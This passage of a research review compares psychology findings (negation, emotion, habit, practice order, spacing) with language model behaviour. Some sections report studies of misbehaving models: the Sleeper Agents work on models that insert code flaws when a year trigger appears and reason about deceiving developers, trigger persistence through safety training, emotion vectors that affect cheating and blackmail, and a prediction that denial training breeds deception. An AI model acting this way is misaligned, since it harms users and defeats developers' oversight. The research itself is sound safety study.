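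*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about how models compare with people. The researchers tested six models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models favored the right word in 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers found both suppression of the negated concept and, more prominently, construction of a new one. For example, a model may represent "not gas" as something that favors "solid" and "liquid". The paper cites neuroscience research suggesting that people also construct a negated meaning, which would make models resemble people.

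The two experiments' results may differ because "not a gas" leaves only a few obvious alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" could describe almost anything. The experiments also draw on different accounts of human negation, so showing how a model processes "not" does not establish whether people process it the same way.

Both experiments count against ironic rebound as an explanation of these failures. In at least 95% of the sentence pairs Zhou and colleagues tested, adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right word, though often not far enough. Rebound would have shifted it toward the wrong word. Much of the problem came from later layers, which relied on familiar associations and completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers stopped attention in those layers from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy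 rose to between 64% and 69%.

### Training an assistant to have no emotions

The prediction about emotion comes from the persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as a simulated character. Marks and colleagues note that Claude and Gemini models express distress, joy and panic, although nothing in their training obviously rewards doing so. Developers could respond by training the Assistant to say that it has no emotions and to express as few as possible.

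If a warm, friendly person claimed to have no emotions, most of us would suspect the person of hiding them, and might conclude that the person was dishonest. Marks and colleagues predict that a language model will draw the same conclusion about the Assistant if it is trained to deny having emotions. Training an assistant to sound eager when users are aggressive could have a similar effect, because the model might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it. The Assistant might then become more deceptive in general, though Marks and colleagues hope the deception would be limited to white lies.

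By Bayes' rule, denying feelings is evidence of concealment only if a character with hidden feelings is more likely to do it than a character with none. An honest machine with no feelings would also deny having them, and science fiction contains many such machines. The argument is therefore strongest for an assistant that otherwise behaves like a person.

The argument also combines two claims. The first is that the emotion, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, survives the training, as disgust did in Gross's experiment. The second is that the training teaches dishonesty, which Gross did not study. Experiments relevant to the first claim appeared in the months after Marks and colleagues published the argument.

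### Is there an emotion to hide?

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each emotion and used the stories to compute a vector for that emotion, much like a persona vector. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the activity of the "terrified" vector.

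The vectors also affected what the model did. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to rate each activity, much as chess players are rated from their games. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, these representations also influence how often the model cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail.

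However, the vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, whoever it belongs to. The researchers found no lasting neural activity that amounted to a mood of the Assistant, although the model can still use information about earlier emotions in the context. This weakens the comparison with Gross's participants, whose feelings continued while they hid them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) similarly objects that these representations change the output without reorganizing attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

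Imitation is probably the main reason for the resemblance. A model has to represent fear and anger to predict what frightened and angry people will write. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the steering experiments do not rule out this explanation, because a representation that helps to predict text will change what the model writes when someone strengthens it.

### Does calm training only hide the distress?

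Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, came closest to testing whether an emotional state survives training against its expression. They gave models number puzzles with no solution, told them repeatedly that their answers were wrong, and had another model rate the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70% of replies from Google's Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, with outbursts such as "IM BREAKING DOWN". The figure was below 1% for models from other companies. After pretraining alone, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, but fine-tuning increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

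To make Gemma's replies calmer, the researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm ones and trained the model to prefer the calm ones. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Training on calm replies alone did not work.

Two results suggest that this training changed more than the wording. Measured signs of negative emotion in the middle layers fell substantially, even on highly frustrated replies. Training only layers 30 to 35 also worked nearly as well as training all of them, while training only the layers from the 40th onward had little effect. If the training had simply blocked expression, changing the later layers might have been enough.

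After the training, Gemma could still sound distressed. When the researchers gave the calmer model the beginning of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations scored at least 5, about the same share as for the pretrained version. In the earlier relapse experiments, a model likewise stopped producing a behavior but kept much of what it needed to produce it. A model can have the ability to write distressed text without having a hidden feeling, just as an actor can sound distressed without being upset.

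Human psychology could also have predicted the success. Gross found that people who reinterpret a situation feel less emotion, unlike those who only hide their reactions. The calm replies came from prompts that encouraged something similar to reinterpretation, for instance by telling Gemma that it didn't take tricky puzzles personally. Someone who compared the training to reinterpretation would have expected the internal signs to fall, while someone who compared it to hiding would have expected them to remain, and the analogy gives no way to tell which comparison is right.

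Soligo and colleagues still worry that more capable models could learn to hide emotions and act on them, but this is conjecture. They advise particular caution about penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, because this can remove a useful warning sign without removing the cause. The original problem may already be less common. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways to provoke the same frustration in Gemma 4, and none worked.

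### Denial and self-report

Gemma learned to answer calmly, not to deny having feelings. Several other experiments study such denials. *The Geometry of "As an AI, I Don't Have Feelings"* (2026), a community post, reports that models' internal activity differs between pleasant and unpleasant news even when they respond to both with the same denial. After the internal direction associated with denial was removed, 4 of 16 models gave reports that varied with the news. One of the models then expressed gratitude and relief at news of a cancer remission. But any model that understands the news must represent whether it is good or bad, and a person would usually express gratitude at such news.

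A better test puts a known state into the model and checks whether the model can report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) trained five models to affirm that they have internal states, and four of them became better at detecting the inserted states. All five improved when they were trained to affirm only a functional equivalent of internal states. This suggests that learned denial suppresses some accurate self-reports, as the concealment account would predict.

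*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found no such improvement for pain. The experimenters added a representation of pain to a Qwen model that had been further trained not to deny feelings. A probe could distinguish the pain from sadness at least 98% of the time, but the model never named it. With one wording of the question, the model reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials, even when the experimenters had added nothing. Removing the denial changed what the model said without making it more accurate, so a false denial does not by itself show that a model could report the state if developers let it.

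None of these experiments tested whether training an assistant to deny emotions makes it less honest about other things. A test would need at least two copies of a model, one trained to deny having feelings and one trained to be equally unemotional without the denial. If Marks and colleagues are right, the first copy should lie more often than the second about unrelated subjects. They also suggest explaining to a model why developers want a standard answer about emotions before training it to give one. A third copy trained this way could show whether the explanation prevents the harm.

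## Habit and the persistence of heavily trained responses

Psychologists define a habit as a response that continues after its outcome has lost its value. Absent-mindedly driving to the office on a day off is a habit in this sense, but driving there to collect a forgotten phone is not, although the two trips look the same. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, by which a model seems to have a habit if it gives a familiar answer to a changed question or keeps a behavior through later training.

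### The devaluation experiment

The standard test was first used on rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that caused nausea, until these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the pellets and the injection at separate times.

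In the last stage of such an experiment, the rats can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive. If pellets did arrive, a rat would learn directly that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without them, a rat can press less only if it combines its knowledge that pressing earns pellets with its knowledge that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed when it drops for this reason. If the rat presses as much as before, the lever itself seems to trigger the response, and psychologists call it a habit.

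Adams and Dickinson's group later reported that the result depends on practice. After moderate training, rats pressed less for the spoiled food, but after much longer training they kept pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites many replications of this overtraining effect. But *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions but responded to it after 16, the reverse of the usual order.

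### Five failures in people

The overtraining effect has been much harder to find in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) found no sign of it in the five experiments, with 304 healthy participants, reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Participants pressed pedals to avoid a shock or a loud noise, or keys to earn points or snacks. The researchers then devalued one outcome, for instance by disconnecting an electrode or letting people eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more.

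In the last experiment, one group pressed a key about 2,100 times in one day and another about 11,400 times over three days. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by similar amounts. Some of the other experiments were weaker tests. In the first, for example, "extensive" training meant only 33 trials with each signal. De Wit and colleagues accept that longer training might have produced habits, and cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit.

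Two of the five experiments closely followed a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and others, the only earlier success in people. Two other groups also failed to replicate it, and suggested that many participants had formed habits after a single day, so further training could make no difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that some people still wanted the food. They replaced the snacks with money, so that responding for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Training length again made no difference among 107 students, and most behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who seemed to respond out of habit were more likely to have misunderstood the devaluation.

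People probably do form habits, but experimenters have to look for them differently. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) describes a phone game in which participants could look for gold whenever they liked. Those who played for ten days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who played for three, although a separate measure of each person's behavior did not differ between the groups. Other experimenters have found habitual responses when people had to answer very quickly.

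An engineer who expects a heavily trained model to form habits "as people do" is therefore relying on a finding that researchers have struggled to produce in people. A model that shows an overtraining effect resembles rats more clearly than people, but the absence of the effect is little evidence that a model differs from people, because they usually don't show it either. The devaluation test is still useful because researchers can apply it to any learner whose actions have outcomes.

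### Stored value or repetition?

Researchers who build learning agents usually equate habit with model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed action with planning. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, explain the difference. A planning agent has a model of what each action leads to and uses it to work out what to do. A model-free agent stores a value for each action and looks it up. For an action with an immediate reward, the update is

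Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value, r is the reward and η is the learning rate. This has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a single signal. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.3, ten presses raise Q from 0 to 0.972. If the pellets then become nauseating while the lever is out of reach, Q stays at 0.972, and the agent keeps pressing. A planning agent would take the new value of the pellets into account and stop.

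Stored values explain why a response can survive devaluation, but not why this requires long training. After 100 presses, Q is almost 1, hardly more than after ten. The theory therefore needs a second part, in which control shifts from planning to stored values with practice. Evidence from people also counts against the theory. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies in which people who relied more on planning adjusted better to devaluation, while their reliance on model-free learning made no difference.

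Miller and others (2019) proposed instead that actions become habits through repetition, whatever reward they bring. In a simple version, each performance of an action changes its strength H by

H ← H + α(1 − H)

where α sets the speed. Suppose two rats press a lever equally often, but one gets a pellet every time and the other only half the time. The stored values settle around 1 and 0.5, whereas the habit strengths are equal.

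Fine-tuning on examples resembles learning by repetition, because the update makes an example reply more probable whether or not that reply led to a good outcome. Fine-tuning by reward depends on outcomes, but it usually adjusts the probability of replies directly instead of storing a value for each one.

An overtraining effect could also appear in a model because of simple arithmetic that has nothing to do with human habits. Suppose that a single score determines the choice between two replies, and that each training example raises the score by 0.1 times the remaining error (1 minus the probability of the trained reply). Once that reply is nearly certain, its odds grow in proportion to the number of examples, to about 100 to 1 after 1,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 after 10,000. An instruction that divides the odds by 300 would then leave the reply with a probability of 25% after 1,000 examples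 and 77% after 10,000. This assumes that the instruction is equally strong in both cases, which may not be true of a real model.

### Familiar answers to changed questions

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the story made sense without a trick. They gave nine models 30 riddles and 30 altered versions, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions, and about nine in ten of their errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick.

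People did the opposite, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. This doesn't show that models are more prone to habit than people, because the human scores exclude answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while the models had probably read many of the riddles in training. A fairer comparison would test people who know the riddles by heart.

Comparing riddles within the models gives better evidence. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that familiarity caused some of the errors. The result could also be explained without an analogy to habit. In the training text, a question that begins like a particular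 riddle is usually followed by that riddle's answer, so a model that predicts text well will tend to give that answer.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors when it tested older models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Prompts that asked for more structured reasoning reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Fascendini and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, so their figures may overstate how often the same models would fail with it. One of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognized most of the altered riddles even without extended reasoning.

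Simple errors have also become rarer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, including some that require a model to suppress its usual output. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception, which has little to do with habit.

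A fixed answer can also be mistaken for knowledge. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers were prime. When they tested composite numbers, the March version still mostly answered "Yes" and the June version mostly "No". Neither version seemed to be checking the numbers, so the apparent loss of ability was mainly a change in the default answer.

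None of these experiments tests for habit in the psychologists' sense, which would require devaluation, or making the outcome of a response no longer worth having. They instead alter a riddle so that a different answer is correct. A model that is trying to answer correctly but misreads the altered riddle would make the same mistake as one responding out of habit.

The altered riddles are closer to the Einstellung effect, in which a practiced method keeps people from noticing an easier one. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. After several problems that required filling the largest jar and pouring some of it into the others, many people used the same method to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although 23 − 3 is enough. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) looked for this effect with word puzzles from a television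 quiz, but the misleading clues in those puzzles depend on associations between words, not on practice with one method.

### Behavior that survives later training

Nikishin and others (2022) found that when agents that learn by trial and error were trained too heavily on their first experiences, they learned the rest of their task worse, even with plenty of new experience. Resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience helped, which suggests that the problem was in the weights, not the data. As Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, these agents lost an ability. A habit, by contrast, is a disposition, and it can persist in an animal that can still learn something else.

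*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and others at Anthropic, describes the best-known case of persistent behavior in a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left much of this behavior in place, especially in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers.

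In later work, persistence depended on the setup. Price and others (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read headlines about events after the end of their training data. Ordinary safety training removed this behavior well, but was less effective when the trigger was a simple phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger of the models they tested. The learning rate probably matters too, since it affected how much of a suppressed behavior survived in Luo and colleagues' networks.

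The behavior in *Sleeper Agents* may have persisted more because of the trigger than because of the amount of practice. Much of the safety training used prompts without the trigger, so it had little direct effect on the response to the trigger, just as a rat that never hears the tone again has no chance to unlearn its fear. To isolate the effect of practice, an experimenter would have to vary the length of the first training and keep everything else the same. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a similar experiment, which has not yet been run. It would train a language model on human feedback and on rewards for completing tasks, varying the order of the two and the length of each.

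### A devaluation test for a language model

Schulz and Scheuber describe a devaluation test for an AI agent. The experimenter uses reward to train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, makes an outcome worthless, and then tests both without feedback.

For a language model, the test could be a text game with two mines. Digging in the red mine earns silver, and panning in the blue mine earns copper. The model can exchange either metal for reward, but each action carries a small penalty. One copy of the model trains for 500 rounds and another for 50,000. The experimenter then tells both copies that silver has become worthless and has them play again, with their weights fixed and without showing them what they earn. Suppose both copies still pan on 95% of visits to the blue mine, but the first digs on only 5% of visits to the red mine and the second on 60%. That would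 be the pattern psychologists call habit. If both dug on 60% of visits, overtraining could not be the reason, and weak goal-directed control would be a more likely explanation.

The result would be hard to interpret without several checks. Both copies should be able to say that digging produces silver and that silver is worthless, and they should refuse to buy silver. These checks matter because poor devaluation produced apparent habits in people. Both copies should also stop digging on request in an unfamiliar mine. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may come from limited ability instead of the absence of a goal. Giving an untrained copy a description of the long training would show whether the description alone produces the behavior. Training another copy to imitate the same number of digs without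 reward would help separate the effect of repetition from that of stored value.

The experimenter could instead devalue silver through further training in which selling it earns nothing. This training is closer to the procedure with rats, but it changes weights that digging may also depend on. A control copy of the model would need equally long training on an unrelated metal.

Behavior alone may still not show whether an agent keeps digging because its habit is strong or because its goal-directed control is weak. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest silencing the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. This should make the agent sensitive to devaluation again if habit is the cause, but not if goal-directed control is weak. The test requires finding separate pathways inside the model, and a language model may not have them.

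Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates people with habits, but takes those habits from a prepared list of 571 everyday behaviors. Its agents can therefore show what habitual behavior looks like, but not whether training produces it.

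## Two ways of learning: blocked and mixed practice

A teacher has to choose the order of practice as well as the amount. A student can do twenty problems of one kind before starting the next, which psychologists call blocked practice, or do all the kinds in random order, which they call interleaved or mixed practice. Blocked practice is unrelated to Kamin's blocking effect, in which one signal prevents learning about another.

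### Which order helps people

People sometimes learn better from blocks and sometimes from a mixture. In *Optimal sequencing during category learning*, Noh, Yan and colleagues (2016) tested whether this depends on what people are learning. They showed 132 people 64 lines, each labeled with the name of one of four robots that had supposedly drawn it. For some participants, a simple rule such as "short and steep" described each robot's lines. For others, the researchers rotated the boundaries between the categories by 45 degrees, so no simple rule worked and people had to weigh length and angle together. Some people saw all 16 lines by one robot before moving on to the next, and others saw all the lines in random order.

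When there was a simple rule, people later labeled 55% of lines correctly after blocked practice and 46% after mixed practice. When there wasn't, they labeled 55% correctly after blocked practice and 61% after mixed practice. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the reversal was. A second experiment with 192 people and more complicated images showed the same pattern. From all their data, Noh and colleagues estimate that blocked practice helps by about 7 percentage points when there is a simple rule, and that mixed practice helps by about 5 when there isn't.

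These effects are modest, and the margin of error around the benefit of mixing nearly includes zero. *What you learn is more than what you see* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2015) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that no single factor explains when each order works better, although the type of category and the delay before the test both seem to matter.

Noh and colleagues explain their results with a dual-process theory, in which people have two systems for learning categories. One tests explicit rules and depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Blocks help this system because people can work out one category at a time. The other gradually links what people see to a response, without any rule they could put into words. Mixing helps this system because it makes people give up sooner on looking for a rule. However, *Asking the right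 questions* warns that few tasks isolate one system, since people often look for rules even when gradual learning would work better.

### Why blocks fail in weight training

This finding is usually a poor guide to training a model. Sorting the examples into blocks whenever a simple rule governs the task risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* traces the idea to a 1989 experiment by McCloskey and Cohen, who taught a network to add one to each of the numbers from 1 to 9 and then to add two. The network rapidly lost what it had learned about adding one.

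Blocks of a single category are especially bad for a network, because the right answer never changes within a block. Suppose that a network chooses between labels A and B, and that a number b inside it raises the score of B for every item. Each example changes b by

η(y − P(B))

where η is the learning rate, P(B) is the probability the network gives to B, and y is 1 if the right label is B and 0 if it is A. When the examples are mixed, the A's push b down, the B's push it up, and the pushes roughly cancel. In a block of B's, every push is upward, so the network can reduce its error by answering "B" to everything. A simple rule for telling the categories apart offers no protection, because the network doesn't need the rule to get through the block.

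The first direct comparisons with people also found a large difference. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), people learned by trial and error which trees would grow in each of two gardens. Leafiness mattered in one garden and branchiness in the other. People who spent 200 trials on one garden and then 200 on the other did better on a final mixed test than people who practiced both in random order. They did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although they had practiced only one such change. An image-recognition network trained on the same task did very well with mixed trials, but with blocks it fell to chance on the earlier garden after every switch. When the researchers rotated the rules to make them hard to put into words, the order of practice no longer affected people's accuracy.

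Networks can avoid some of this forgetting. Flesch and colleagues reduced it by first letting a network learn, without labels, how the trees varied. In *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) discuss an experiment in which people learned how events unfold in a café and in a bar. People learned better from blocks than from a mixture, while the reverse was true of a standard network. Lu and colleagues then built a network that infers which situation it is in and represents each one separately, much as rats seem to infer a new cause when shocks stop. This network reproduced the human advantage for blocks while still learning by changing its weights.

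Blocked practice can harm people's learning too. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks*, Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the right key depended on the combination of a dot's color and direction. For example, yellow dots moving up and blue dots moving down required the same key. In one training order, half of the combinations dominated at first and the other half later. Almost all the simulated networks trained this way did well by the end of training, but none did well on the final test of all the combinations. The researchers therefore predicted that this order would also harm people, despite earlier evidence in favor of blocks, and the prediction was correct. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* also challenges the view that people and networks differ fundamentally when they learn one task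 after another.

### A network that learns in both ways

The experiments on weights may have compared a person working out a rule with the wrong kind of learning in a network. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, propose that in-context learning behaves like the explicit system and in-weight learning like the gradual one. They tested this with a simplified version of the line task, which had 64 items in two categories, varying on two features with eight values each. The network was given 16 items from each category to learn from, and the other 32 were kept for testing.

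The experiment varied the category rule and the study order in a two-by-two design. Either one feature determined the category, which made the rule simple, or the researchers rotated the category boundary so that both features mattered. The 32 study items appeared either in two blocks or in a mixed order.

One group of networks started with random weights and could learn only by changing them. Another group first went through metalearning, which means training on many small tasks so that a network learns to pick up new ones from its context. These networks saw 12,000 category tasks, and the researchers then fixed the weights and gave them new tasks in the context. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, give the detailed scores:

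| Learner | Simple rule, blocked | Simple rule, mixed | No simple rule, blocked | No simple rule, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Noh and colleagues, first experiment) | 55% | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Network, weights only (studied items) | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 97.9% |
| Network, context only (new items) | 99.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 62.8% |

The network that learned only in its weights did much better with mixed examples than with blocked ones, whether or not the task had a rule. After blocked examples it scored exactly 50%, which is what a network would get by giving every item the label of the last block. In-context learning worked best on rule-based tasks, where it also benefited from blocked examples.

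Russin and colleagues then let the metalearned networks change their weights as well. When the task had a simple rule and the examples came in blocks, the examples in the context were enough for near-perfect answers from the start. When there was no simple rule, the context was not enough, so the networks had to learn by changing their weights. They got 100% of the studied items right after mixed training but only 61.8% after blocked training. The same network could therefore learn better from blocks in one task and from mixing in another.

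The networks match people less closely than this suggests. The main comparison uses scores from before the weights changed for rule-based tasks, and from after for the other tasks. Before any weight changes, the networks scored higher with blocked practice on both kinds of task. Afterwards, most of that advantage had disappeared on the rule-based task. Noh and colleagues found both effects in people on the same test at the same point. They also warned that mixed practice might work better for people when there are only one or two categories or the rule is very simple. The networks' task had two categories and a rule about a single feature, so it isn't clear that people would do better with blocked practice on it.

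### Blue alligators

A second task better tests whether the networks had learned a rule. In an experiment by Dekker and others (2022), people learned where colored animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Color might determine the column and animal the row. Someone who has learned that blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2 can place a blue alligator without having seen one. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations and had to work out the other 16. After blocked practice, with one color or one animal at a time, 47 of 58 people managed this, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed practice.

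Networks that Russin and colleagues trained from random weights learned all nine studied combinations from mixed practice, but they could not place new combinations after either mixed or blocked practice. After metalearning on similar grids, networks with fixed weights placed every new combination correctly when the examples came in blocks, and 23.3% when the examples were mixed. These networks almost always failed when the researchers rotated the grid. When the weights could change, the networks learned the studied combinations on the rotated grid much better from mixed practice (100%) than from blocks (63%). On the ordinary grid, blocks still gave better results for new combinations after the weights had changed, so the advantage of blocks there did not depend on testing early.

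### Few errors, little weight change

Russin and colleagues use the size of the error to explain how the two kinds of learning interact. If the context already makes the right label 99% probable, the error is 0.01, compared with 0.5 if the context leaves it at 50%. When the model can already predict the label from context, its weights therefore change little, much as in Kamin's experiment.

The researchers tested the explanation by making networks ignore each example in the context with some probability. The more examples a network ignored, the worse it did on new tasks, the more errors it made during training and the more its weights changed. But it also remembered the studied items better when they were no longer in the context. Russin and colleagues compare this with experiments, some of them by Frank, in which people learned very quickly when they had few items to keep in mind. Brain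 recordings of these people showed weaker signs of surprise at the outcomes, and they remembered less later.

Another experiment separated two kinds of order that always go together for people. A person who studies in blocks holds related examples in working memory and also learns from them one block at a time. With a network, an experimenter can put the examples within each context in blocks but shuffle the weight updates, or do the reverse. On the ordinary grid, the network placed new animals well only when the examples in its context were in blocks. It forgot earlier items only when the updates came in blocks and the errors were large. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance to people, because it shows which kind of order causes which effect.

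### Where the advantage for blocks came from

Russin and colleagues partly built the advantage for blocks into their networks. All 12,000 tasks in the metalearning stage had simple rules and blocked examples, so the networks handled examples in that form best. When the researchers used rotated grids for metalearning instead, the networks could solve new rotated grids in context, with an advantage for blocks, but failed on the ordinary ones. A rule counted as simple for a network if the network had met that kind of rule before. This may be partly true of people as well. Flesch and colleagues found that blocks helped people most when they already tended to sort trees by leafiness and branchiness.

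Russin and colleagues reply that the advantage of blocked practice also appears in language models with no training on these tasks. They described the nine studied combinations in words to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, without changing the models' weights. Llama 2 placed 93.9% of the new combinations correctly after blocked examples and 83.0% after mixed ones. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, but its sample was smaller and the difference was not statistically significant. Both models did badly on rotated grids.

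This is a better test than the one with small networks, because the researchers could not control what the language models had learned. It shows that training on ordinary text can produce an advantage for blocks, but it does not show that the cause is the same as in people. Noh and colleagues attribute the human advantage to limited working memory, and the networks have no such fixed limit. Russin and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the advantage from human writing, which tends to put related things together. If so, the models resemble people here because they imitate human writing, and the resemblance could weaken or disappear in a model trained on differently organized text. Both models are several years old, and current ones may solve the task in any order.

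### Does spacing help a model?

Mixed practice also spreads out the repetitions of each item. People usually remember material better when they review it at intervals than when they repeat it all at once, which psychologists call the spacing effect. This effect is one of the best-established findings in memory research, but a similar result in a model can have a very simple cause.

Suppose that each repetition removes 30% of the remaining error, and that half of what has been learned is lost each day. Three repetitions on the first day bring the strength of the memory to 0.657, which falls to 0.08 by the fourth day. One repetition on each of the first three days leaves it at 0.22 on the fourth. Spacing gives the higher strength here only because the last repetition was more recent. If the test comes one day after the last repetition in both cases, strength is higher after the single day of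 repetitions, at 0.33 compared with 0.22. Experiments on people usually measure the delay from the last repetition, and spacing still helps over longer delays, so recency alone cannot explain the effect in people.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports a spacing effect in a simulated store of 100 facts that became noisier with age. After 30 simulated days, the store retained 99% of the facts repeated at wide intervals and 23% of those repeated all at once. But the paper notes that this difference may only reflect how recently the facts were last repeated, and the experiment did not train any weights.

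The same problem affects a test of spacing within the context. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) describes giving a model a list of facts and later repeating the list. The repetition helped more when ten copies of "Humpty Dumpty" separated it from the original list. But this spacing also put the repetition closer to the questions, so recency could explain the larger benefit.

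*When to Review* (2026) describes a method, modeled on flashcard programs, for training that updates a model's weights. The method scores from 0 to 5 how well the model still predicts each training text, and uses a review schedule to decide when to train on that text again. It applies the schedule to both old and new texts. To show that spacing itself helps, such a method would have to beat random review with the same number of repetitions and the same delay after the last one.

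How a model learns later facts may affect whether it remembers an earlier fact more than how it learned the earlier one. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), the experimenters trained a model on an original fact and then on ten later ones, and repeated this for 24 original facts. When they taught the later facts by repeating the same statements, the model could still correctly answer questions about only 8% to 9% of the original facts. When they used varied examples for the later facts, that rose to 44% to 48%. Whether they had taught the original fact by repetition or with varied examples made little difference. A theory based only on how someone studied the original material would not predict the effect of the later training.

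### Which system corresponds to which process

The evidence supports comparing people's explicit rule learning to in-context learning, and their gradual learning to changes in a model's weights. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave people and small networks the same task in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*. Seven images and seven numbers appeared in a ring, and the right answer was always the number three places clockwise from a given image. Learners could find this rule or memorize the number that went with each image.

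When all the images were equally common in training, people got 86% right on new images, which required the rule, but did no better than chance when they had to answer from memory. When a few images dominated, they got 97% right when answering from memory and only 17% on new images. The networks switched between the rule and memory in much the same way.

The order of training affected people and networks differently. People who first saw varied images did better with the rule than people who started with a few common ones, and they memorized the common images equally well. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield had predicted this before collecting the data. The networks lost whichever strategy they had learned first. A network's ability to use its context is itself stored in its weights, so later training can overwrite it, whereas people who had found the rule could then memorize images without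 losing it. In this respect, the two processes in a model are less separate than the two systems that psychologists propose.

Even so, the corrected comparison is more useful than the direct one. It explains why blocks can help a model learn from its context but cause forgetting when training changes its weights, and it suggests keeping related examples together within each training text while shuffling the order of the texts. It also predicts that people should learn better from mixed practice on the rotated grid, where color and animal no longer have separate meanings. Dekker and others did not test this prediction.

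## Fast and slow thinking: when written reasoning helps or hurts

Dual-process theories are better known for reasoning than for learning. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces these labels to Stanovich and West. A standard example comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. On the usual account, System 1 supplies "10 cents", and only people who make the effort to check it get the problem right.

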